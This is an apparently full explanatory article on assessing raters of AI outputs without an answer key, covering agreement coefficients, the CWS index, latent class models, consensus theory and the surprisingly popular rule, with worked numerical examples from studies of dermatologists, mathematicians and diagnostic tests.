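The rows use different kinds of coefficient, so small gaps between them mean little. But the same dermatologists did both of the tasks in their rows, and their agreement fell by more than half when they moved from comparing pictures to judging diagnoses. The instructions had told them to flag a diagnosis only if it was clearly wrong, not merely unlikely. The sample probably made the task harder than usual, because Gröger and colleagues drew cases evenly across the range from those the crowd workers found obvious to those they found doubtful. On a third task, spotting images that did not belong in the collection, alpha was 0.60, with a confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.85. Gröger and colleagues attribute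 the wide interval to the imbalance between problem images and normal ones.

Agreement between the mathematicians varied considerably around the average. One pair of graders had a kappa of 0.77 on proofs that the AI systems wrote from a plain prompt, but 0.48 on proofs written after a prompt to reason step by step. Another pair's kappa rose from 0.69 to 0.83. Each figure is based on 55 proofs, so some of this variation is probably noise. All three graders also had a reference solution. Raters of new results do not have one, so experts may agree less on new proofs, as the First Proof referees' disagreements suggest.

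Before the experts began, Dorm and Vesterbacka set minimum agreement levels of 0.80 for whether an answer states a claim and 0.667 for a three-way version that also allowed "contradicts". The experts reached only 0.53 and 0.49, so Dorm and Vesterbacka declined to call their AI judge adequate, which is to the credit of a company testing its own product. Agreement also varied by topic, from 0.75 on sepsis to 0.20 on immunology, though the immunology figure is based on only 16 claims.

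*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these projects, but it is harder to use as evidence of agreement between raters. In the study, 48 experts graded more than 1,300 AI-written proofs at university level. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The reported correlation of 0.69 is between the experts' consensus and an AI judge, GPT-5.2 Pro, so it does not measure how far the experts agreed with each other. The consensus score also would not show that one expert had found a gap in a proof if the third sided with the expert who had passed it.

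If three dermatologists often disagree about which diagnoses are clearly wrong, we learn little about one of them when she alone flags a diagnosis. It is more surprising when only one of them flags near-duplicate images, and more likely that someone made a mistake.

### Agreeing that an answer is wrong, but not why

Raters can agree about whether an answer is correct and still disagree about whether it has a particular flaw. Beesetty gave twelve AI models mathematical word problems in eleven languages. One of the twelve, Claude Sonnet 5, also judged whether each answer was correct and whether the model that wrote it had noticed a necessary detail and then dropped or misused it. Native speakers who judged 179 of the same transcripts agreed with Claude almost perfectly about which answers were correct (kappa 0.93), but hardly better than chance about the dropped or misused details (0.09).

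When Beesetty put the second question to a second native speaker of each language, the two sets of human verdicts agreed at 0.66 on the 121 transcripts where both gave a definite answer, which suggests that the question is not too vague to answer reliably. The inspector disagreed with the human raters mostly because of its instructions. When the same AI model was given the human raters' instructions word for word, it agreed with the second group at 0.64. The human raters had all seen the same illustrative example, however, which may have led them to the same narrow reading of the question. Before a developer decides that a dissenting rater sees more or less than her colleagues, it is worth checking that she is answering the same question.

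Some of the disagreement came from an error in the test. One problem is to find what percentage of a group of puppies have spots. In the English version, one owner's puppies are spotted, but the Bengali and Chinese translations leave this out. The official answer is 89%, while the translated text supports 11%. The inspector usually blamed the AI models for dropping a detail, but the native speakers mostly did not. One of them wrote, without being asked, that the spots had not been mentioned. Beesetty found the error by separating the disagreements by language and reading the problems involved, which a single coefficient for the whole set would have hidden.

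### Why agreement cannot pick out the better rater

Suppose 10 of 100 outputs are flawed, five obviously and five subtly. Two raters trained in the same place flag only the five obvious ones. They agree perfectly, with kappa and alpha both at 1, but they have missed half of the flaws. Adding more raters with the same training would leave alpha at 1, because they would miss the subtle flaws too.

A third rater then joins who flags all ten and makes no mistakes. Alpha for the panel drops to 0.73, below Krippendorff's standard of 0.80. A manager trying to improve the panel's reliability could bring alpha back to 1 by dismissing her.

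If the subtle flaws do not exist, her five extra flags are all mistaken, but the record of who flagged what is the same and alpha is again 0.73. The manager would be dismissing the best rater in the first case and the worst in this one, and cannot tell from kappa or alpha which case it is. The statistical models add the further assumptions needed to estimate accuracy from patterns of agreement.

Screening raters on agreement is a normal part of data collection. Gröger and colleagues gave their 933 crowd workers test cases to train them and to filter out careless or hostile ones. For near-duplicates and out-of-place images, the answers came from unanimous agreement among experts. This is a sensible way to catch people who click at random, but it would be a poor way to recruit raters for subtle flaws, because a worker who noticed something that every expert had overlooked would have lost marks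 for it.

High agreement with a panel can also come from holding opinions that fall between those of its members. In Dorm and Vesterbacka's study, the main AI judge had a mean kappa of 0.59 with the individual experts, who had only 0.48 with each other. Dorm and Vesterbacka describe this as alignment with a noisy panel, not superiority to it. A judge whose verdicts fall between those of three disagreeing experts can agree with each of them more than they agree with one another, even if the middle position is wrong.

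When two raters give opposite verdicts on an output, at least one of them is wrong. If two raters disagree on 6 outputs out of 100, they made at least 6 errors in their 200 verdicts, so their average accuracy is at most 97%. Agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because raters who agree on every output can be wrong about all of them.

### When more than one rating is defensible

That argument assumes that each output has exactly one right verdict. Guerdan and colleagues question this assumption in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (NeurIPS 2025). They use "rating indeterminacy" for cases where the criteria allow several reasonable interpretations, so a rater could consider more than one rating of the same item correct. Most rating tasks still make the rater choose one.

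Two raters can have the same opinion of a proof and still label it differently. Both may think that a proof with a sketchy step could fairly count as flawed or sound, depending on how strictly they read the instructions, yet one ticks "flawed" and the other "sound". If 20 of 100 outputs are like this and each rater chooses at random, they will disagree on about 10 of them even though neither has made a mistake. Feng and colleagues describe the same kind of split among the experts who judged Aletheia's eighth proof, who hardly disagreed about the mathematics.

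Guerdan and colleagues studied how to choose AI judges by comparing them with human raters. They propose asking raters for a response set, meaning every rating they consider reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, the usual method, which makes raters choose a single rating, could select a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one selected using response sets.

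When only one rater flags an output, response sets, in which raters mark every verdict they would accept, show whether her colleagues actually disagree with her. Under forced choice, colleagues who passed the output seem to disagree even if they would also accept "flawed". If they accept only "sound", somebody has made a mistake or is using a different standard. However, a rater who marks both verdicts whenever she is uncertain can't be wrong about those outputs. The form therefore needs separate options for "both are defensible" and "I don't know", because an invalid step that breaks a proof is a flaw even if a rater can't decide about it.

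The wording of an "unsure" option may affect how often raters choose it. In Beesetty's study, the first group of native speakers could answer "Not sure" but never did in 179 judgements. The second group could answer "Unclear" and did for 21 of 142 transcripts. The kappa between the groups is 0.65 if those 21 are counted as "no" and 0.47 if they are counted as "yes".

### Testing one rater alone

A rater's consistency with herself does not depend on her colleagues' opinions, so measuring it cannot penalise her for noticing flaws they miss. The simplest test is to give her some outputs twice. Dorm and Vesterbacka repeated eight screens for each expert. The repeats need to be disguised or delayed, since a rater who remembers her first verdict will probably give it again.

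Consistency alone is easy to achieve, because a rater who passes everything is perfectly consistent. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau therefore combined it with discrimination, the extent to which a rater gives different ratings to different things. They set out the method in *Empirical Assessment of Expertise* (2003). The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS, also carries the name of the statistician William Cochran, who had proposed a similar ratio for comparing measurement scales:

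CWS = discrimination ÷ inconsistency

Discrimination is the variance between the rater's average ratings of different outputs, multiplied by the number of times she rated each. Inconsistency is the average variance among her repeated ratings of the same output. Suppose that three raters score four outputs twice each, from 0 (no flaw) to 10 (a fatal flaw):

| Rater | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
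|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1, 3 | 7, 9 | 2, 2 | 8, 8 | 24 | 1 | 24 |
| Ben | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 6 | 5, 5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Carl | 2, 8 | 9, 3 | 1, 7 | 8, 6 | 3.3 | 14 | 0.24 |

Ann's average ratings are 2, 8, 2 and 8. Their variance is 12, which doubles to a discrimination of 24. Her repeated ratings differ by 2 points on two outputs and not at all on the others, for an average variance of 1. Ben is more consistent than Ann, but he hardly distinguishes between the outputs. Carl uses the whole scale but contradicts himself. Random ratings would give an index of around 1, so neither Ben nor Carl has shown any skill. The index depends on the outputs as well as the rater, because a batch with hardly any flaws gives even a good rater little to distinguish. It is therefore only comparable between raters who judged the same set.

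In *Performance-based assessment of expertise* (2002), Shanteau, Weiss and colleagues tried the index on data from three earlier studies of professionals. It detected differences between groups of auditors with different levels of expertise, and subtler differences between agricultural judges with different specialities. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because people in a more expert group can still be wrong.

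*Criteria for performance evaluation* (Weiss, Brennan and colleagues, 2009) compared CWS with accuracy on two tasks with known answers. Twenty students did mental arithmetic under time pressure, and twelve golfers putted towards a target from nine positions. The rank correlation between CWS and accuracy was 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for putting. With so few people, the true correlations could be much lower or higher, but CWS does seem to carry some information about accuracy. Rankings based on closeness to the group's consensus correlated highly with accuracy in both tasks. This supports using agreement to judge raters, at least where people's errors scatter around the right answer. The case for agreement is weaker with subtle flaws, because most raters may err in the same direction.

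A rater can score well on CWS by consistently tracking the wrong feature. Suppose that outputs 2 and 4 are much longer than the other two. Ann's index is 24 whether she found serious flaws in the longer ones or dislikes long proofs. Weiss and Shanteau accept this point and regard discrimination and consistency as necessary for expertise but not sufficient.

AI judges show that the worry is realistic. Gonzalez and colleagues ran theirs at a setting meant to make the results reproducible, so a judge should give the same proof nearly the same score every time. If it also gave different proofs different scores, its CWS would be very high, because its inconsistency would be close to zero. Yet one of these judges, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 74.8% of the proofs that the human experts had failed. Its scores also rose slightly with the density of mathematical typesetting in a proof (a correlation of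 0.16), which suggests that it gave proofs some credit for looking rigorous.

A tester can partly answer the objection by changing an irrelevant feature, such as padding a proof with harmless remarks. If Ann's ratings rise, she is responding to length, and if they stay the same, length does not explain her ratings. In the third study that Shanteau, Weiss and colleagues reanalysed, on personnel selection, raters' responses to irrelevant attributes of job applicants were more informative about the raters' expertise than their responses to relevant ones. Experts may therefore differ from novices more in how well they ignore irrelevant information than in what they notice.

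This test covers only the features that somebody thinks to change, and the tester must know which features are irrelevant. For example, a rater might consistently mark down proofs that contain the phrase "by a standard argument". She may have learned that AI systems tend to use the phrase where a step is missing, even if her colleagues see a prejudice about style. Removing only the phrase would show whether she reacts to it. To find out whether she is right to, somebody has to check whether steps are really missing where the phrase appears.

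## Statistical models that estimate accuracy without an answer key

Suppose three raters judge the same outputs and nobody knows the right answers. Two good raters will usually agree, because both are usually right. A poor rater will agree with either of them less often. The agreement rates between pairs of raters therefore provide some information about each rater's accuracy, and under strong enough assumptions they determine it exactly.

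### Working out accuracy from agreement

In the simplest case, half of the outputs are flawed, each rater is as likely to be right about a flawed output as about a sound one, and the raters' errors are conditionally independent.

Let p_i be the probability that rater i is right. Raters i and j agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

a_ij = p_i p_j + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j)

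Doubling both sides, subtracting 1 and factorising gives

2a_ij − 1 = (2p_i − 1)(2p_j − 1)

The quantity 2p − 1 measures how far a rater is from guessing. It is 1 for a rater who is always right, 0 for one who tosses a coin, and −1 for one who is always wrong. Counting how often two raters agree gives the left side of the equation. One pair of raters gives one equation with two unknowns, which is not enough to solve for either, but three raters form three pairs, which give three equations with three unknowns.

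Suppose that the first and second raters agree on 74% of outputs, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The left sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third cancels everything except the square of the first rater's distance from guessing:

(2p_1 − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64

So 2p_1 − 1 is 0.8, and the first rater is right 90% of the time. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.6 and 0.4 for the other two raters, so their accuracies are 80% and 70%.

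This method can also favour a rater who sees more than her colleagues, even when they outvote her, as long as they are at least slightly better than chance. If the agreement rates were 0.58, 0.58 and 0.52, the accuracies would be 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. When the first rater disagrees with both of the others, her own verdict gives odds of 9 to 1 that she is right. Each colleague's verdict divides those odds by 1.5, which leaves 4 to 1 in her favour.

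The calculation needs a lot of data, however. With 100 outputs, an agreement rate of 62% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If chance had moved the third rate in the first example from 62% to 57%, the formula would have given the first rater an accuracy of 102%.

### Two answers that fit equally well

The number 0.64 has two square roots, 0.8 and −0.8. If 2p_1 − 1 is −0.8, the three accuracies are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which produce the same agreement rates as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Few people would take the lower accuracies seriously, since they would mean all three raters do much worse than random guessing.

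The choice is harder when appearances mislead. Suppose half the proofs in a batch are polished but contain a hidden gap, and the rest are clumsy but correct. An expert ignores the style and is right 90% of the time. Her two colleagues are swayed by it and are each right only 30% of the time. The expert agrees with each colleague on 34% of the proofs (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), and the colleagues agree with each other on 58%.

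Accuracies of 0.1 for the expert and 0.7 for each colleague give the same three rates. More proofs would not help, because the two explanations predict the same frequency for every combination of verdicts. An analyst who assumes that most raters beat chance has to choose the second explanation, and so ranks the expert last. The weaker assumption that the raters' average accuracy is above one half would not distinguish the explanations either, because the average is exactly one half in both.

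### Estimating the answers and the error rates together

Flaws usually appear in far fewer than half of outputs, and many raters miss flaws more often than they raise false alarms. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses this more general problem for patient records, where clinicians' entries contain errors and the true answer may be unavailable. Its model gives each observer a separate error rate for each possible true answer. For raters who flag or pass outputs, that means a sensitivity and a specificity.

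If we knew which outputs were flawed, we could count each rater's errors, and if we knew the error rates, we could use Bayes' theorem to find out which outputs were probably flawed. Dawid and Skene's method alternates between the two:

1. Start with a rough probability that each output is flawed, such as the share of raters who flagged it.
2. Treat these probabilities as if they were correct, and calculate the share of flawed outputs and each rater's sensitivity and specificity. An output with a 70% chance of being flawed counts as 0.7 of a flawed output and 0.3 of a sound one.
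3. Use the new error rates to recalculate the probability that each output is flawed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

No round can lower the likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the raters' actual verdicts. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", although it can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

The method can rank the best rater last even when the model fits the data perfectly. In the earlier panel, two raters who trained together flag only the five obvious flaws in 100 outputs, while a third also flags the five subtle ones. If the analyst starts from the majority vote, five outputs count as flawed and 95 as sound. In step 2, the first two raters therefore appear perfect, while the third appears to have raised five false alarms, for a specificity of 95%. Step 3 then treats every output that the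 first two raters passed as sound, because they supposedly never miss a flaw, so the third rater's lone flags have no chance of being right. The second round gives the same numbers, and the procedure stops.

A different starting point would not correct the estimate of her accuracy. Raters with these error rates would, on average, produce exactly the verdicts that the panel gave, so no other solution can fit better. In truth, the first two raters catch only half of the flaws and always miss the same ones, but the model excludes this explanation because it assumes conditional independence.

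### Two tests in two populations

With only two raters, a single batch of outputs does not contain enough information to estimate their accuracy. Their verdicts form a table with four cells (both flag, both pass, or either one flags alone), which provides three independent numbers. But the share of flawed outputs and two error rates for each rater make five unknowns.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved the equivalent problem for medical tests by adding a second population with a different rate of the disease. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, the second table adds three numbers but only one unknown, which gives six numbers to determine six unknowns.

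Hui and Walter applied this to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, using data on 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people from a study at a sanatorium in Missouri. The estimated share with tuberculosis was 2.7% in the first group and 71.7% in the second. The Mantoux test missed an estimated 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. Among 362 patients in the sanatorium study with culture-confirmed tuberculosis, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%. These rates are close to the estimates, but the comparison is not fully independent because the same study supplied the second population. It also covers only missed cases, not false alarms.

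Hui and Walter's equations also have a mirror-image solution, in which 97% of the people from the school district have tuberculosis and both tests misclassify nearly everyone. Hui and Walter point out that only prior knowledge can exclude this solution, such as knowing that the standard test, the Mantoux, has some practical value. Doctors had good reason to believe this, but a developer may have much less reason to believe it about raters of subtle flaws.

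A developer could try the method with one batch of outputs from an older AI system and one from a newer system that makes fewer mistakes. But the newer system's mistakes may also be harder to see, in which case the raters' sensitivity would differ between the batches and the calculation would fail. Splitting one batch at random would keep the sensitivity constant, but both halves would have about the same share of flaws, so the second table would add no new information.

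Researchers have also used the method to study human judgement. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, describes how Joseph Gastwirth and Michael Sinclair applied it to 411 American trials for burglary or car theft, in which researchers had recorded both the jury's verdict and the judge's. Gastwirth and Sinclair used the two crimes as the two populations. They estimated that juries acquitted 19% of guilty defendants and that judges would have convicted none of the innocent ones. The second estimate has a standard error of 40 percentage points, so it is nearly worthless. Spencer also questions whether error rates are constant across trials, since some cases are harder than others and the strength of the evidence varies. Misleading evidence can also lead both the judge and the jury to the wrong verdict.

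### Consensus theory

Anthropologists face the same problem in fieldwork. An ethnographer who asks informants about local plants or illnesses may know neither the correct answers nor which informants are knowledgeable. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) proposed estimating both from the pattern of agreement among informants. In their model, an informant knows the answer to a question with probability D, called competence, and otherwise guesses. Half of the guesses on a true-or-false question are right, so the informant's accuracy p is D + (1 − D)/2. Competence is therefore 2p − 1, and the model leads to the agreement equation derived above.

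Romney and colleagues tested the model by giving 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions with known answers to 41 students at the University of California, Irvine. The competence they estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with the competence they calculated from the answer key. Using the estimates to weight the students' answers gave the correct answer to 39 of the 40 questions.

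They then repeated the exercise with only four students, two strong and two weak, and still recovered 37 answers. The four had split evenly on ten questions, which a majority vote could not have settled, and the weighting settled seven of these correctly.

The full group got only one question wrong. Most students mistakenly thought the star of *Spartacus* had the last name Burton. Romney and colleagues comment that one can never guard against such errors completely. To check the model's assumptions, researchers test whether a single underlying factor accounts for most of the pattern of agreement. The data passed this test easily, with the first factor more than five times as large as the second. But one misleading question in 40 has little effect on the test, and a few subtle flaws in a large batch of outputs would have little effect too.

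Romney and colleagues also assume that each person's competence is positive and the same on every question. This suits ethnography fairly well, because when an ethnographer asks what a community calls a plant, the community's shared answer is the correct one, so the majority is rarely wrong. But whether a proof has a gap doesn't depend on what the raters believe, so most of them can be wrong about it.

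Medical images have a truth of the second kind. In *Assessing rater performance without a 'gold standard' using consensus theory* (1997), Weller and Mann applied the model to readings of elbow X-rays and compared the results with follow-up data. The model assumes that a rater's sensitivity and specificity are equal, so they also simulated 1,200 sets of ratings to test what happened when the two differed. With highly competent raters, the model accurately estimated both competence and diagnoses even when the two differed. But a developer who already knows that all the raters are highly competent has much less need to validate them.

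### Similarity to other raters

A simpler method is to rank raters by their average rate of agreement with each of the others. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (*How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, 2019) proved that this works under certain conditions. They also tested it on four sets of decisions whose correct answers were known, comparing each person's average agreement with their accuracy.

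| People | What they judged | Rank correlation between similarity and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 101 radiologists | 155 mammograms | 0.56 |
| 40 dermatologists | 108 skin lesions | 0.83 |
| 90 forecasters | 94 geopolitical events | 0.84 |
| 99 quiz takers | 1,000 pairs of cities (which is larger?) | 0.84 |

In the medical data, the researchers measured accuracy as the average of sensitivity and specificity. They also selected people by how similar their decisions were to other people's on some cases, then scored them on different cases. About 20 to 30 decisions were enough to identify good performers reliably. Good performers tended to decide alike, but poor performers did not, presumably because there are many ways to be wrong.

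These are impressive results from real professionals, and they are a serious argument against treating every dissenter as a neglected genius. The proof shows where the method stops working. If N people make independent decisions, the expected difference in average similarity between persons j and i is

(p_j − p_i) × (N − 2)/(N − 1) × (2p̄ − 1)

where p̄ is the average accuracy of everybody else. If p̄ is above one half, the more accurate person has the higher similarity. If it is below one half, the order reverses. In the panel with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the average agreement rates are 0.70, 0.68 and 0.64, which is the right order. On the misleading proofs, the expert has a rate of 0.34 and her colleagues have 0.46.

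Average accuracy was well above one half in all four data sets, but Kurvers and colleagues found that similarity correlated with accuracy only on "kind" cases, where the majority was right, and not on "wicked" cases, where it was wrong. They acknowledge that their method does not select people who solve the wicked cases. Those cases matter most here, because whenever one rater correctly flags a flaw that everyone else missed, the majority is wrong.

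Ranking raters by similarity can also fail when flaws are rare. In a batch where 5% of outputs are flawed, the earlier rater with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.96 agrees with an equally good colleague on 91.1% of the outputs. A rater who passes everything without reading it agrees with the same colleague on 92.2%, because the colleague passes that many, so the idle rater would rank first. If 17% of the outputs were flawed, as in the mammogram data, the good rater would rank first, agreeing with the colleague on 88% of outputs compared with 83% for the idle rater. Kurvers and colleagues suggest trying kappa in place of raw agreement, which would at least give the idle rater a score of zero.

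### When raters make the same mistakes

All the models so far treat agreement as evidence of accuracy, but raters also agree when they make the same mistakes. Statisticians call errors conditionally dependent when they coincide more often than chance would produce. A model that assumes independent errors counts the extra agreement as evidence of skill.

Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, show how large the effect can be. Latent class analysis covers models like Dawid and Skene's, which treat the true answer as a hidden category. Pepe and Janes fitted such a model to the results of three hearing tests on 666 subjects without using the true diagnoses, then compared its estimates with the truth.

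| Hearing test | Sensitivity: model | Sensitivity: true | False alarm rate: model | False alarm rate: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 66% | 13% | 40% |
| 2 | 76% | 63% | 13% | 36% |
| 3 | 90% | 75% | 31% | 54% |

The model overstated every test's sensitivity and understated every false alarm rate, by a factor of three for the first test. It also estimated that 54% of the subjects had impaired hearing, when 42% did. It still ranked the tests correctly by sensitivity, which might have been enough for a developer who wanted only a ranking. In the published version of the paper, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), Pepe and Janes write that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails.

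Spencer's explanation for this optimism builds on work by the statistician John Uebersax. Under widely applicable conditions, fitting the model amounts to choosing the hidden categories that minimize the raters' error rates. The categories then represent whatever the raters jointly detect best, which may not be the flaws a developer cares about.

One of Spencer's examples is very close to a shared blind spot. Frauke Kreuter and colleagues asked 954 graduates of the University of Maryland three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a bad grade, and checked the answers against university records. Among people who had a D or an F, 26% failed to report it on the first question, but the model's estimate of that rate was 2%. Someone who has forgotten a bad grade, or is embarrassed by it, will probably leave it out however the question is worded, and the model treats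 three consistent denials as evidence that there was no bad grade.

*A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) shows that estimates of sensitivity, specificity and the share of positive cases can all be biased if an analyst assumes the wrong kind of dependence between tests. A poor fit often does not expose this mistake. With few tests, comparing the fit of different models may not reveal which one is right.

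Three raters can produce eight combinations of verdicts on an output, and the frequencies of those combinations provide seven independent numbers. The model with conditional independence already has seven unknowns (two error rates per rater and the share of flawed outputs), so none are left to test that assumption. Four raters provide 15 numbers for nine unknowns, leaving six. But four raters form six pairs, and each pair might make the same errors on flawed outputs, on sound outputs, or on both, so there are 12 possible kinds of dependence, too many to estimate together from the six remaining numbers.

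Adding more raters helps only slowly. According to *Latent Class Analysis*, an article about tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, with ten or fewer tests it is typically very difficult to distinguish two common forms of dependence between them. In one, all the tests do better on cases with stronger signs. In the other, some cases are so clear that every test gets them right. Few developers can afford ten specialists per proof, and even with ten, the two forms could imply different error rates for the same raters.

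### What can rescue the models

The most effective remedy is to verify some of the outputs. In the example of the misleading proofs, the expert was right 90% of the time under one explanation and 10% under the other. Suppose the developer picks one proof on which she disagreed with both colleagues and has someone establish whether it is correct. She is right about such a proof 98% of the time if she is a real expert, but only 2% of the time under the other explanation. A single check in her favour therefore multiplies the odds that she is a real expert by 49, which no number of unverified proofs could do.

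Albert and Dodd examined this remedy, in which a more reliable test establishes the truth for a fraction of the cases, in *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters* (2008). A summary from the US National Institutes of Health reports that verifying even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence. The checks need to be more accurate than the raters' judgments. If the person who verifies an output misses the same flaw as the raters, the error enters the model as a fact. Checking only disputed outputs also will not reveal flaws that every rater missed, but a tester can study such flaws by planting some.

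Another remedy is to recruit raters with different training. *The Expected Parameter Change (EPC) for Local Dependence Assessment* (2018) gives the example of two radiologists who may rate X-rays similarly because they trained in the same hospital, and warns that such dependence can severely bias the estimates.

Suppose a fourth rater, who trained elsewhere, joins the panel in the example with five obvious and five subtle flaws. She catches all the obvious flaws and four of the subtle ones, and raises no false alarms. In the best-fitting solution, nine outputs now count as flawed, the first two raters' estimated sensitivity falls from 100% to 56%, and the third rater has one supposed false alarm instead of five. Adding two more raters from the first two raters' school instead would have left the original estimates unchanged.

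But the third and fourth raters could have agreed because they shared a mistaken belief, and the model would then have counted four false alarms as real flaws. Different training makes this less likely, although raters from different schools may still have read the same textbook. The developer has to judge the risk from what she knows about the raters, because the flags alone can't reveal a shared mistake.

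Analysts can also add the dependence to the model. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends specifying it in advance where possible, from knowledge of how the tests work. For raters, that might mean allowing correlated errors between two people who learned from the same guidelines. Each such allowance adds unknowns to estimate from the same data. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, found that adding dependence left their model with more unknowns than the data could determine. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, used simulations to test a method that can pull the dependence terms towards zero when analysts don't know which ones are needed.

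Raters sometimes make the same mistakes because some outputs are harder than others. Suppose three raters each judge 95% of the 80 ordinary outputs in a batch correctly, but only 30% of the 20 misleading ones. Their errors are independent within each group, and half the outputs in each group are flawed. Their true accuracy is 82% overall. Each pair of raters agrees on 84% of the outputs, which gives an estimated accuracy of 91% under the agreement equation.

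Adding item difficulty to the model can correct part of this error. In a common version, a competent rater's accuracy falls towards 50% as outputs get harder. This is reasonable for outputs that leave raters guessing, but it cannot represent outputs that lead most raters to the wrong answer. If the analyst fits the 20 misleading outputs separately and lets accuracy fall below 50%, two mirror-image solutions again fit the data equally well. The raters agree on 58% of those outputs, which is the expected rate whether each rater is right 70% or 30% of the time.

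## Scoring raters on how well they predict one another

Two explanations can fit a panel's verdicts equally well, and collecting more verdicts of the same kind will not show which is correct. A developer can also ask each rater to predict what share of the other raters will call the output flawed. These predictions show what raters know about each other's knowledge. *Bayesian Truth Serum*, an MIT page about this work, calls this meta-knowledge. Peer prediction is the general term for scoring a rater by how her reports relate to other people's, without an answer key.

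### Why votes and confidence are not enough

In an experiment in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017), most people answered yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (The capital is Harrisburg.) Most also said, correctly, that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. Weighting the votes by confidence did not correct the Philadelphia answer, because people on both sides were about equally sure. But people who answered yes on Philadelphia expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while people who answered no expected to be in the minority, because they knew the right answer and could see why others would get it wrong.

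An idealised version of the two questions shows that no formula based on votes and confidence could have worked. Suppose everyone knows that 20 in 21 people would answer yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and two in three if it were not. For Columbia, two in three would answer yes if it were the capital, and one in six if it were not. Before consulting their own memories, people put the odds at 7 to 5 in favour of yes for Philadelphia and 2 to 1 in favour of no for Columbia. They then use Bayes' theorem to update those odds on what they remember.

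| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who answer no | 83% | 83% |
| Share expected to answer yes, on average | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The two cases have identical votes and confidences but different correct answers, and only the expectations distinguish them. Prelec and colleagues also prove more generally that, even with unlimited respondents, votes and confidences are compatible with any possible answer being correct.

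### The surprisingly popular answer

Their solution is to choose the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. The rule grew out of the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Prelec published in 2004. Weaver and Prelec (2013), who tested it mainly on recognition questions in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, describe it as an incentive for honest answers about private matters such as opinions and tastes. Each answer earns

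ln(share of people who gave it ÷ share that people expected to give it)

where the expected share is a geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Respondents also lose points if their own predictions are inaccurate.

Suppose 70% of raters call a proof sound and 30% call it flawed, and on average they expected 15% to call it flawed. The minority answer, "flawed", scores ln(0.30/0.15), or about +0.69, which is higher than the score for "sound", ln(0.70/0.85), or about −0.19.

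To see why this could be right, suppose the raters all know that a third of proofs of this kind contain a hidden gap, that 30% of raters notice such a gap, and that 5% wrongly report one in a sound proof. By Bayes' theorem, a rater who flags the proof should think it 75% likely to be flawed, and a rater who passes it should think it 27% likely. The raters who flag it therefore expect 23.8% of the panel to do the same, while the others expect 11.7% to flag it. The actual share is 30% if the gap is real, which is more than either group expected, and 5% if the proof is sound, which is less than either expected. A majority vote would call the proof sound in both cases.

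The general proof follows the same steps. A rater who is unsure of the truth predicts a vote between the one she would expect if the output were flawed and the one she would expect if it were sound. An answer gets more votes when it is true than when it is false, so unsure raters underestimate support for the correct answer.

Prelec and colleagues extend the method to identify the better-informed raters. With two possible answers, the value for the flaggers is their share of the panel, multiplied by one plus the ratio of the passes they expect to the flags that the other side expects:

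0.30 × (1 + 0.762/0.117) ≈ 2.25

The same calculation for the raters who passed the proof gives 0.70 × (1 + 0.117/0.762), or about 0.81. The first value is 2.8 times the second, which matches the ratio of the probabilities that the two groups gave to the flaw (75% and 27%), even though nobody had to report a probability. But everyone who gave the same verdict gets the same value, so a developer would need many outputs to tell individual raters apart.

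The guarantee holds only if the panel is very large and the raters agree on how the votes would come out if the output were flawed and if it were sound, reason by Bayes' theorem, and give conditionally independent verdicts. Even then, the rule finds only the best answer given what the raters know, so it cannot reveal a flaw that none of them noticed.

The rule still works under some departures from the ideal, such as when raters predict the votes only for the possibility they think more likely. But raters who find the prediction too hard may guess an even split, which moves the result towards the majority verdict. In the example, if 45% of the panel did this, the average expected share of flags would rise to about 31%, and the rule would pass the flawed proof.

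### How the rule did in experiments

Across 490 questions, the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions where the researchers also asked for confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. It made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, though that difference could be due to chance.

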